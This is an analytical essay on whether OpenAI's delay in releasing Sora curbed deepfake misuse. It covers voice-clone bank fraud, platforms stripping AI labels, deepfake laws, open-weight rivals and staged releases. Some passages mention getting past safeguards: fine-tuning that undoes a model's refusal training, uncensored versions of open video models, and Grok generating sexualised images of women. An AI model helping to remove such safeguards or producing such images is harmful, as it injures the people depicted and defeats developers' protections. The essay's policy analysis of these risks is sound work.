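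Other counts are also low. The German Marshall Fund's list, which begins in September 2023, has 133 entries. The News Literacy Project found that "cheap fakes", made without AI, were seven times as common as AI-generated content in its collection of misinformation about the US election. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) found that deceptive items were only a fraction of the political deepfakes in another database, even during elections.

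All these databases miss fakes that nobody reported, such as those in private chat groups. Kapoor and Narayanan made the cost estimates themselves, and they had already predicted that AI wouldn't cause a flood of misinformation. The cost of a single fake may also understate what AI changes. A campaign that wants one video can easily afford a few hundred dollars, but a thousand different videos would cost hundreds of thousands.

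If a public Sora had doubled the amount of AI-made misinformation in the US campaign, the total would have risen by an eighth, because there were seven cheap fakes for every AI fake. Sora would probably have added less than that, since its videos were silent and users had to pay for a subscription. Two of the biggest falsehoods of the final weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, spread widely without a convincing video, and PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that AI didn't drive either one.

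The 2024 figures are less reassuring about later generators. Sora 2 was free and had sound, and fake arrest videos made with it drew millions of views within weeks. Daniel Schiff, one of Wack's co-authors, told PolitiFact that deepfakes seemed quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility. Counting deceptive items doesn't measure that effect, since a video can make people angrier at the other side even if they know it is fake.

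Governments and companies prepared for the elections, but their main steps in early 2024 were not responses to Sora. On 8 February 2024, after the fake Biden robocall and a week before OpenAI announced Sora, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on robocalls covered AI voices. On 16 February, the day after the announcement, 20 technology companies pledged to work against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They had presumably negotiated most of the pledge before Sora became public.

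### Voices as passwords

Banks had good reason to distrust voice checks long before OpenAI asked them to. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account with a clone of his voice, made with a free ElevenLabs service and five minutes of recorded speech, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. A year later, before the Voice Engine preview, ABA Banking Journal (2024) warned American bankers that voice checks had a reputation as one of the most vulnerable ways to identify a customer by a physical trait.

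Regulators acted cautiously after the preview. In an October 2024 letter, New York's financial regulator suggested that firms avoid authentication by text, voice or video, according to the law firm Kramer Levin's *NY Department of Financial Services Releases AI Cybersecurity Guidance*. The letter imposed no new requirements, according to another law firm, Mayer Brown, in *New York State Department of Financial Services Issues Industry Letter on Cybersecurity* (2024). Since November 2025 the regulator's rules have required two different kinds of proof of identity for access to a firm's systems, but a physical trait can still be one of them.

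The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the US government, went further. The final version of its *Digital Identity Guidelines*, published in July 2025, says that voice comparison "SHALL NOT be used". The December 2022 draft restricted the use of physical traits in general but did not ban voice comparison, and neither did the next draft, published five months after the Voice Engine preview.

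OpenAI's preview came early enough to have had some influence on NIST's guidelines, but NIST doesn't mention it, and other cloning tools had spread widely by then. NIST wrote the guidelines for government systems, so banks can ignore them.

Many banks still accept a customer's voice as proof of identity. In July 2025, nearly 16 months after the preview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told banking executives and regulators at a Federal Reserve conference that this was "a crazy thing to still be doing" (Fortune, 2025). In November 2026 Lloyds, the bank whose system Cox had fooled, still invited customers to log in by saying "My voice is my password". Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID* page tells customers that only they can get into their accounts this way. It also advises people who use speech synthesisers not to enrol, because some synthesisers have the same voice.

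Other companies make similar promises on undated pages. Ulster Bank's *Voice ID* assures customers that "nobody can copy your voiceprint", and the American broker Fidelity says that a voiceprint can't be duplicated. These companies may have added checks for synthetic speech that they don't advertise. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* describes bankers adding verification steps against cloned voices and faces. Even so, telling customers in 2026 that nobody can copy their voice is misleading.

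Banks can reasonably argue for keeping voice checks as one safeguard among several. HSBC UK (2021) credited its voice system, which had more than 2.8 million active customers, with stopping almost £249 million of attempted fraud in a year. This figure is the bank's own and predates cheap voice cloning. However, fraudsters can also steal or guess the answers to security questions, so a bank that replaced voice checks with more questions might not be any safer.

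Some suppliers have stopped selling voice biometrics, and others have continued. Amazon and Google left the market, partly because better synthetic speech made a damaging failure more likely, according to an analyst quoted in CX Today's *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating*. The analyst also thought their products had never suited the biggest banks. A Massachusetts credit union with nearly 200,000 members was adopting a voice system from another supplier, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*. In August 2026, Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* announced a new voice check for call centres, with one-time passwords as an optional extra.

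OpenAI's warning was correct, but there is no well-known example of a bank that dropped voice log-ins because of it. Cox had already given a more convincing demonstration by breaking into a real account, and even that didn't persuade the bank to stop using them.

### Labels on AI videos

Social networks had a more direct role. OpenAI was relying on provenance marks to deal with videos that contain nothing forbidden but mislead through their captions. One such mark, C2PA metadata, can help viewers only if the site showing the video keeps and displays it.

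In October 2025 journalists made a video with Sora, confirmed that its metadata identified it as AI-generated, and uploaded it to eight big platforms with the default settings. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the metadata. Only YouTube added a notice for viewers, who had to click on the video's description to see it. It labeled the clip "altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI.

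This was one video tested once, so it can't show how often each platform labels AI videos. But getting the same result on all eight is good evidence that none of them reliably kept the metadata at the time. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) also reported in December that platforms that could detect AI videos didn't always tell viewers right away. Nabiha Syed, the head of the Mozilla Foundation, said social media companies "should have been prepared".

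Platforms had ample time to prepare and, unlike banks with voice log-ins, had promised to act. Six companies began developing the metadata standard in 2021. TikTok and LinkedIn both said in 2024, the year of Sora's long preview, that they would use it to label AI-generated video. Meta and Pinterest promised to use it for images but not for video. The Post's test took place 20 months after OpenAI announced Sora and ten months after its release.

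OpenAI also left gaps in how it marked videos. According to The Washington Post, the version of Sora 2 for outside developers added neither a visible watermark nor the metadata. The Decoder found that the download button kept the metadata but saving the same video through a web browser's right-click menu removed it, so a user could lose it without meaning to hide anything.

Viewers who ask a chatbot instead are unlikely to get a useful warning. In the test where chatbots failed to recognise most Sora videos without watermarks, they also rarely told users that they couldn't identify AI-generated videos. ChatGPT did so in 2.5% of tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%, according to NewsGuard. The Decoder reports that Grok said one video was authentic because it came from "Sora News", a broadcaster that doesn't exist.

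Better labelling would probably be worth the effort. Researchers at the Open University and the University of Colombo found that labels were an effective way to tell people a video was fake, according to The Post. In October 2025 California's governor signed a law that will make large platforms display this kind of information prominently. Legislators had passed the bill by mid-September, before Sora 2 came out, so fakes made with that model can't have prompted it.

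### What prompted the new laws

The United States and the United Kingdom both responded to sexual deepfakes with legislation.

| Measure | What it does | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act: criminal offence | Bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes | In force since 19 May 2025 |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act: duty on platforms | Requires removal within 48 hours of a valid request | In force since 19 May 2026 |
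| UK offence for abuse-image generators | Bans making, adapting, possessing or supplying a model built to produce CSAM | Announced in February 2025 |
| UK power to test models | Lets authorised bodies check whether a model can produce CSAM | Proposed in November 2025 |

The American law was a response to harm that had already happened. Teenagers in Texas and New Jersey campaigned for it after classmates made fake nude pictures of them in autumn 2023, months before OpenAI announced Sora. Senators introduced the bill in June 2024, and President Trump signed it in May 2025.

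Congress then gave platforms another year to set up a removal process. When X users began asking Grok to undress women at the end of 2025, publishing a fake nude was already a federal crime, but X did not yet have to remove such images within 48 hours. That requirement would not have covered many of the pictures anyway, because the Act's definition of an intimate image generally excludes someone in a bikini. OpenAI closed the Sora app three weeks before the removal requirement took effect.

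In Britain, the warning came from analysts watching offenders. The IWF began monitoring AI-generated abuse images in early 2023 and published its first report that October, four months before OpenAI announced Sora. In July 2024 it warned that the technology would rapidly increase the amount and severity of such material. The government announced the offence for image generators 16 months after the first report. By early 2026 the bill was still in the House of Lords, though the IWF expected it to become law within weeks. Meanwhile, the charity's yearly count of AI abuse videos had risen sharply.

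British ministers acted before most of the recorded videos appeared, but Parliament didn't pass the law in time to stop them. An earlier law might not have stopped many of them, since offenders can run these models privately and may live abroad. The IWF notes that US federal law has no specific offence for abuse-image generators, and that the European Union was still negotiating one.

Legislators can act much faster once the harm is widespread, as South Korea's did. After the 2024 wave of deepfakes in its schools and universities, the country made it a crime to possess or even view them, and raised the maximum sentence for making and sharing them to seven years.

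The British testing power could make future delays more useful. Making child abuse images is a crime in the UK even if the only purpose is to test a filter, so developers and charities can't prompt a model to see whether it will produce them. With legal permission, a body such as the IWF could test a model during a preview and report a failure while the developer could still fix it.

### Why extra time often goes unused

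Banks, platforms and legislators work slowly, and a developer's preview gives them little reason to hurry. Banks would have had to replace a system their customers liked, and platforms would have had to label popular videos as fake. OpenAI could recommend these changes but couldn't require them.

In Commey's model, defenders had about a 40% chance of finishing in time if they had ten months and needed a year on average. A year looks optimistic for banks, since Lloyds was still accepting voices as identification almost four years after Cox's break-in. If defenders need five years on average, the chance falls to about 11%. Even that estimate assumes misusers have no substitute when the preview begins, but anyone who wanted to clone a voice in March 2024 could already use ElevenLabs.

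OpenAI could have asked for more in return for waiting. For example, before releasing Sora 2, it could have asked the big platforms to show that they preserved and displayed its metadata. The platforms might have refused, and OpenAI would have risked losing users to competitors while it waited. But without such a commitment, a delay protects the public only if other institutions choose to act during it and finish before another tool makes the same misuse possible.

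## Did rivals' releases make the delay pointless?

Keeping a video generator from the public achieves little if people can do the same harm with another one. For Sora, this objection depends on three claims:

1. People could get a substitute during the delay or soon after it.
2. The substitute was good enough for the misuse in question.
3. People who would have misused Sora used the substitute instead.

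The objection fails if any of these assumptions is false. Rival generators were open to the public for more than half of Sora's ten-month delay, but it is much less clear that misusers switch from one tool to another.

### What people could use while Sora was closed

Video generators were available before OpenAI showed Sora. The American start-up Runway had sold access to its Gen-2 model since June 2023, according to the Tom's Guide article *Runway’s ‘better and faster’ Gen-3 AI video model is coming*. Runway later promised that Gen-3 would be much better at detail, consistency and movement, so Gen-2 left plenty of room for improvement. Stability AI had also published the weights of its video model, Stable Video Diffusion.

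Closer rivals arrived in the summer of 2024. The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou unveiled Kling (TechNode, *Kuaishou unveils Sora-like model, claims it can generate two-minute videos*, 2024), offering it at first by invitation. In July, the company announced that people anywhere could try the beta version (Kuaishou, 2024). Luma AI released Dream Machine about a week before Runway announced Gen-3 (TechRadar, *This new OpenAI Sora rival makes frighteningly realistic AI videos*). Runway opened Gen-3 to paying users two weeks after announcing it (The Decoder, *Runway's Sora competitor Gen-3 Alpha now available*).

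| Date | Model | Developer | What the public could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Gen-2 | Runway | Use it as a hosted service |
| November 2023 | Stable Video Diffusion | Stability AI | Download the weights |
| 15 February 2024 | Sora | OpenAI | Watch sample videos |
| 6 June 2024 | Kling | Kuaishou | Use it by invitation |
| June 2024 | Dream Machine | Luma AI | Use it as a hosted service |
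| 1 July 2024 | Gen-3 Alpha | Runway | Use it with a paid subscription |
| 25 July 2024 | Kling | Kuaishou | Use the beta version worldwide |
| 3 December 2024 | HunyuanVideo | Tencent | Download the weights |
| 9 December 2024 | Sora | OpenAI | Use it with a paid subscription |
| 26 February 2025 | Wan 2.1 | Alibaba | Download the weights |
| July 2026 | H3 | MiniMax | Use it as a hosted service, then download the weights |

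The public had nothing close to Sora for about four months, then had several hosted alternatives for the next six. Gen-3 cost $15 a month for 62 seconds of video, and extra credits cost about ten cents a second, so price would not have stopped anyone who wanted a few short clips.

Safety work may not have caused the delay during the four months when Sora had no close rival, since the February model was probably too slow and expensive to release anyway. If safety work held Sora back only from September or October, Kling, Dream Machine and Gen-3 were already open throughout that part of the delay.

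Open-weight models came later. Tencent's page *HunyuanVideo* (2024) dates the release of the model's weights to 3 December, six days before OpenAI released Sora. Neowin's *Tencent releases HunyuanVideo, a state-of-the-art open-source video generation model* (2024) called it the first major video generator with freely available weights and code, but this overlooks CogVideoX and Mochi 1, two open-weight generators released earlier in the second half of 2024. If OpenAI had kept Sora closed for another year, people could still have downloaded HunyuanVideo or Wan.

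OpenAI's demonstration may have encouraged rivals. Kuaishou said on its website that Kling used technology similar to Sora's, according to TechNode. Kuaishou had probably begun work before February, since four months is very little time to build such a model from nothing, but Sora gave every competitor a model to match. A company that tests its model in secret avoids encouraging rivals in this way but gives the public no warning.

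The dates also show a weakness in Commey's model of substitution, which assumes that people find substitutes at a constant rate, whereas a public launch gives everyone a substitute at once. At Commey's baseline rate, just over a quarter of sophisticated misusers would have found one within four months. But a hoaxer who needed a silent clip of a crowd probably had a low chance of finding a good generator in May 2024 and a nearly 100% chance in July.

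### How far open-weight models trailed

A hosted rival can refuse the same requests as Sora, so people couldn't necessarily misuse it in the same way. Open-weight models are a more dependable substitute for someone whose requests a hosted service would block.

Developers of open video generators said early on that their models were competitive. *Open Video Gen Closes the Gap* also judged HunyuanVideo competitive with commercial models in performance. Alibaba (2025) announced that Wan 2.1 had come first on VBench, an automated test of video generators, with a score of 86.22%. It was the only open model in the top five. VBench scores qualities such as movement, correct spatial relationships and colour, which are only loosely related to whether viewers believe a video is real.

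Blind votes are a better guide to how videos look to people. Like Arena, the company Artificial Analysis asks voters to choose between two videos from unnamed models. It turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale used in chess. A model rated *d* points higher than another should win about 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes between them.

In spring 2026, open-weight models that generate video with sound were still far behind the best models. The highest-rated one on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* was Lightricks' LTX-2.3 Fast, from March 2026. Its rating of 976 was 235 points below those of the leaders, Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse, and 96 points below that of Sora 2 Pro, a hosted model from September 2025. By that measure, open-weight video with sound was more than six months behind.

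The Chinese company MiniMax caught up with the best hosted models in July 2026 with its open model H3. H3 was the first open model to top one of Artificial Analysis' video rankings, the one for editing existing video, according to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model*. It soon also matched the best hosted models at animating a picture, according to Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* and its newer *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*.

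| Ranking for video with sound | Newest model listed | Best open-weight model | A leading hosted model | Share of votes the hosted model should win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From text | May 2026 | LTX-2.3 Fast, 976 | Seedance 2.0, 1,211 | 79% |
| From a picture | August 2026 | MiniMax H3, 1,184 | Seedance 2.0, 1,191 | 51% |
| From a picture | October 2026 | MiniMax H3, 1,140 | Seedance 2.5, 1,138 | 50% |

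Artificial Analysis sets each ranking's scale separately, so scores from different rankings aren't comparable. But the change of task doesn't explain the improvement. On the August ranking for animating pictures, LTX-2.3 Fast was 236 points behind the leader, almost exactly its gap in the ranking for text prompts.

Parity with hosted models depends heavily on this one release. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, H3 leads with 1,159 points, followed by Pika's H3 Flex, whose name suggests that it is a modified version. The next model, LTX-2.5 Fast, has 939. If MiniMax had kept its weights private, people who wanted to run a model themselves would have had to use one that loses to H3 in about 78% of comparisons. (For animating pictures, the gap to the next open-weight model was smaller, at 84 points.)

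Other companies don't always keep releasing their models' weights. Alibaba's Wan became the dominant open-weight video family on CivitAI, yet Artificial Analysis doesn't mark Wan 2.6 or 2.7 as open-weight. People can still download the older versions, but whether new substitutes appear depends on what a few companies decide.

A model that loses most side-by-side votes may still be good enough to cause harm. Voters compare two clips to pick the better one, but someone scrolling through a social network sees only one and may not be looking for flaws. The fake immigration raid video, for example, drew millions of views despite a misspelt police badge.

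### Hardware and sound

Running a video model at home takes some time or money. Alibaba published Wan 2.1 in a small version with 1.3 billion parameters and a large one with 14 billion. An ordinary laptop can make a five-second clip with the small version in about four minutes, at 480p, roughly the resolution of an old television. That is enough for a crude fake, and one person could make dozens in an evening.

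The best models need more hardware. MiniMax's installation example for H3 uses four graphics processors. H3 has 33 billion parameters, which take up 66 gigabytes at two bytes each, and it uses a second model of about the same size to read the prompt. Some of those parameters don't have to be in memory when the model runs, but the total is still several times what a typical home graphics card can hold.

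Hardware requirements tend to fall after a model's release. Tencent published a version of HunyuanVideo that needed less memory 15 days after the first. It stored each parameter in one byte, which would cut the space for the model's 13 billion parameters from about 26 gigabytes to 13. People who can't run a model themselves can rent a computer or use a website that runs it for them, so hardware is an obstacle mainly for those who want privacy and have little technical skill.

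Good synchronised sound took longer to reach open-weight models. Google's Veo 3 had it in May 2025 and Sora 2 in September. Kling added it on 3 December, according to Kuaishou's *Kling AI Launches Video 2.6 Model with "Simultaneous Audio-Visual Generation" Capability* (2025). Artificial Analysis dates the earliest open-weight model with sound in its rankings, LTX-2, to October 2025, although developers sometimes publish the weights later than the hosted version. So open-weight models gained sound roughly half a year after Veo 3 and matched the leading hosted models after about 14 months.

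This matters more for hoaxes that need speech, such as a fake news bulletin, than for sexual videos, which can humiliate someone without sound.

### Would misusers switch?

Kamachee and colleagues respond to what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that other developers have little reason to add safeguards if Wan is already in circulation. They reply that many offenders aren't determined enough to search for the most permissive tool. A large number are teenagers, and a small obstacle may stop someone acting on impulse.

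Grok provides the best evidence that a new tool can add to misuse even when similar tools are available. Undressing websites were already popular when X users began asking Grok to edit photographs, yet Grok produced sexualised pictures of women in huge numbers. Some of its users may have moved from those websites, and many of the pictures were milder than what the websites produce. But Grok could hardly have had such an effect if everyone who wanted to sexualise a stranger's photograph had already found a way to do it.

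Sora 2 is weaker evidence for the same point. Veo 3 had offered video with speech for four months before Sora 2 came out, but the fake arrest videos that fact-checkers traced in October 2025 came from Sora's free app. However, Sora's watermark also made those videos easier to trace.

People who misuse a tool because it is easy to get may not look for another if it is unavailable. But this is a clearer argument for filters than for delays. A well-filtered hosted model already stops most casual misuse, and delaying its release may send some people to a model with weaker filters.

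Suppose 1,000 people would try to make a forbidden video with a new hosted model, and 5% of them, or 50 people, would get past its filters. If the company delays the release, some of the 1,000 will give up and the rest will switch to a rival's model with weaker filters, where 30% succeed. The delay reduces harm only if fewer than one in six of the 1,000 switch. If 400 switched, 120 would succeed, more than twice as many as if the company had released its model. These percentages are invented, but the break-even share is always the success rate on the company's model divided by the success rate on the rival's, so the better a company's filters are, the less it gains by waiting.

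### The comparison with online piracy

Kamachee and colleagues compare these obstacles to measures against online piracy. Pirated films stayed online, but making them harder to find still changed behaviour. One study they cite concluded that removing pirate links from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, and another found that ranking pirate sites lower moved people toward legal sources.

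The analogy supports their general point that an imperfect obstacle can still work, but it has three weaknesses as an argument for delaying a model.

A film pirate who gives up can buy the film, but there is no legal way to get a sexual video of a classmate. Without a legal alternative, people who want one might give up more readily or search harder, and the piracy figures can't show which.

The figures also measure legal sales, and piracy may have fallen by a much smaller percentage. Suppose every extra sale replaced an illegal copy. If there had been one illegal copy for every legal sale, an 11–14% rise in sales would mean piracy fell by 11–14%. If there had been five, piracy would have fallen by only 2–3%.

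Finally, a search engine can make thousands of pirate sites harder to find, whereas OpenAI's delay kept only Sora from users, much as if one new pirate site had opened late. CivitAI's ban on models of real people is the closest equivalent to search demotion, because it removed many substitutes from a place where people looked for them.

The benefit of deterring casual offenders also depends on whether we count offenders, videos or victims. Imagine 80 casual offenders who each make one video of a different person, and 20 dedicated ones who make 50 each. Deterring all the casual offenders would cut the number of offenders by 80% but the number of videos by only 7%. If the dedicated offenders made about 11 videos of each person, the average on one large forum, the number of victims would fall by nearly half.

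### Do early releases set norms?

Kamachee and colleagues also argue that the first widely available tools shape what people expect and what later developers build. Their example is LAION-5B, a huge collection of pictures and captions from the web that developers used to train Stable Diffusion. Its makers introduced it in March 2022, researchers found child sexual abuse material in it in December 2023, and a cleaned version followed in August 2024. By then developers had been training models on the original for more than two years, and people still use some of those models.

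This is good evidence that an early mistake can last when others can copy and build on it, but not that early caution spreads the same way. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 in 2019 and previewed Sora in 2024, yet Kamachee and colleagues found no mention of a staged release in the documents they read from ten open-weight video developers.

Through the law, one company's safeguards could affect its rivals even if they never chose to copy them. In April 2025, Arkansas passed an act that lets its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that someone has used to make deepfakes, if the developer lacked "reasonable safeguards". Courts will have to decide what is reasonable, and they may well look at what careful companies were already doing.

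### Comparing a release with what already exists

The objection that rivals' releases made the delay pointless is a claim about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people could already do. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing marginal risk. They designed the steps for open-weight models, but the same steps also suit a hosted model whose release was delayed.

An analyst first describes the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The analyst then establishes how much of this harm already happens without the new model and how well existing defences deal with it. The third step is to present evidence of what the model would add. Finally, the analyst considers how easily defenders could respond to the added risk and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

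Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, including one on disinformation. Those six may have been right about the danger, but they hadn't shown that open models increased it. The same gap affects claims about Sora. Showing that testers could make a deceptive clip with it is little evidence of marginal risk unless someone also checks what they could have made with Gen-3 or ordinary editing software.

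Kapoor and colleagues point out that the framework doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and that it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. It can also make a series of releases look safer than it is. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn that small increases in risk can accumulate even when each release looks acceptable on its own. If ten companies each release a model that adds 5% to the existing harm, the total rises by 63%.

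### Sexual deepfakes

The objection that rivals' releases made the delay pointless is weakest for sexual fakes. When OpenAI announced Sora, people had plenty of tools for making them as still images but few for making realistic video. The Internet Watch Foundation's analysts were still finding choppy synthetic videos in 2024 and saw realistic ones in 2025, after the release of HunyuanVideo and Wan. An unfiltered Sora could therefore have given abusers much better video months before they had a good substitute.

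OpenAI probably wouldn't have released Sora without filters, though, even if it had launched earlier. It already had the filters it used for DALL·E, and it could have blocked pictures of real people from the start, as it later did for most users. With those protections, an early release might have added little to the number of sexual deepfakes. So the amount of harm the delay prevented depends mostly on how carefully OpenAI would have handled an earlier launch.

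A substitute's release date can also be misleading, because a tool that is barely usable at release may be good enough for abuse a few months later. According to Kamachee and colleagues, the first people to misuse Stable Diffusion for sexual fakes mostly depicted celebrities. A technique that trained a model to reproduce a particular person's face from a few photographs appeared the next month, and hobbyists then built easier-to-use software around it.

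Kapoor and colleagues judged that stopping the spread of image models was generally not feasible, because many could already run on a phone or laptop. They thought cracking down on models tailored for non-consensual images was feasible and justified. Action against those models and undressing websites probably affects this kind of misuse more than the release date of a filtered model like Sora does.

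### News hoaxes

The objection is strong for organised propagandists from the summer of 2024, because they needed only a few clips, could pay for them and could try several services. TechRadar reported that Gen-3's early examples included realistic faces and imitation handheld footage, which many hoaxes need. Real footage with a false caption was an even cheaper substitute, as the low cost of imitating the 2024 election deepfakes suggests.

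Some casual hoaxers, by contrast, make a fake only when an app makes it easy and entertaining. The first Sora made silent videos and required a subscription, so it was less likely than Sora 2 to attract them. Delaying the first Sora probably prevented some hoaxes between February and June 2024, if OpenAI could have offered it then at all, but few after that.

Delaying Sora 2 until open-weight models caught up would have meant waiting about ten months, until the release of H3. Veo 3 was available throughout, but the spread of fake arrest videos made with Sora suggests that not everyone would have used Veo 3 instead. A long delay might have prevented many casual hoaxes but done little to hinder a state-backed campaign.

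### Impersonation fraud

The objection is strongest for fraud. Voice cloning was cheap and widely available before OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, and fraudsters deceived an Arup employee on a video call before OpenAI announced Sora. The first version of Sora made silent clips, which were little use on a live call, and fraudsters already had face-swapping software for such calls.

Fraudsters also have a strong reason to switch to a rival's generator. A teenager who can't make a fake video may lose interest, but a criminal who expects to steal thousands of dollars has reason to buy several subscriptions and spend a week practicing. Withholding Sora therefore probably prevented very little fraud.

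### Did waiting cost OpenAI influence?

A company that waits may lose users to less careful rivals, and so lose some of its influence over how people use the technology. When Tencent released HunyuanVideo, Neowin noted that Runway and Luma had launched their generators while OpenAI delayed Sora. Some film-makers presumably learned to use those products and stayed with them.

Still, the delay doesn't seem to have shut OpenAI out of the market, since demand was heavy when each version of Sora opened.

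OpenAI later lost its lead. Around August 2025, before Sora 2 came out, models from Chinese companies held 14 of the top 20 places in Artificial Analysis' ranking for text prompts, according to The Information. In 2026, *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* described Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse as the leaders while OpenAI was retreating from video. The first Sora's delay may have helped Chinese companies catch up by August 2025, but they had also had about eight months since its release to improve their models. OpenAI's retreat in 2026 had more to do with scarce computing power than with the delay.

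Any influence OpenAI lost by delaying matters for misuse only if the companies that gain users have weaker safeguards. Some do, but ByteDance tightened Seedance 2.0's safeguards after studios and the public complained, so complaints could also make a rival more careful, not just OpenAI's example.

### Could open-weight models be released in stages?

Open-weight developers can release a model in stages, first hosting it and letting customers fine-tune it, then publishing the weights. Kamachee and colleagues suggest a further stage, in which the developer releases only some of the model's layers and keeps the rest on its own servers. They acknowledge that staging would be harder for small companies and academics to afford.

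The Chinese developer Z.AI released its language model GLM-5.3 in stages, according to Tse and colleagues, who work at Z.AI and the AI-safety organisation Concordia AI. Selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings, then a wider group got hosted access, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This shows that an open-weight developer can stage the release of a leading model. It is weaker evidence that the stages made the model safer, because Z.AI helped write the account.

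MiniMax's H3 had a much shorter hosted stage. In its launch announcement, MiniMax promised to publish the weights "in the coming days", which left little time to learn from users and made it awkward for the company to change its plans. MiniMax also held back the parts of the system that prepare complicated prompts and raise the resolution to 2K. It offers both through its own servers, where automated checks can block unlawful or pornographic material.

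MiniMax's release resembles the partial release that Kamachee and colleagues propose, but withholding parts protects people only from someone who needs those parts. The published model can make video with sound at 768p, which is sharp enough for a phone screen. Users can prepare their own prompts by following MiniMax's guide, and MiniMax has said it will eventually publish the 2K module too.

The licence also requires people in the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States to apply for permission to use the weights. In *Q&A About License*, MiniMax explained that it could enforce safeguards on its own servers but not after people downloaded the weights. It also cited uncertain regulation and a copyright dispute with Hollywood studios. One user replied that nothing would physically stop people in those countries from downloading the model, so only companies would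 comply. Another, who had made an uncensored version of LTX-2.3, asked about doing the same with H3.

Staging would have to change the model itself to prevent that kind of use. If testers find that a hosted generator makes sexual videos of real people, its owner can quickly add a filter, but the filter won't protect anyone once the weights are public. Training a finished model to refuse such requests doesn't help much, because a small amount of further training can often undo it. Tse and colleagues regard removing dangerous material from the original training data as one of the most durable defences, but a developer that discovers the problem during a preview would have to retrain much of the model to do this.

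An open-weight developer gets the most from a preview if it holds one before the final training run or is willing to keep the weights private if the results are bad. Tse and colleagues recommend suspending the release of a model that crosses a limit for unacceptable risk. They also advise developers to test the most harmful version a skilled user could make, because that user can share it with people who have no skill. MiniMax's open-weight video model was well ahead of the others, so a few more months of testing would have kept its capabilities from people who wanted to run such a model without filters, at least until another company released one as good.
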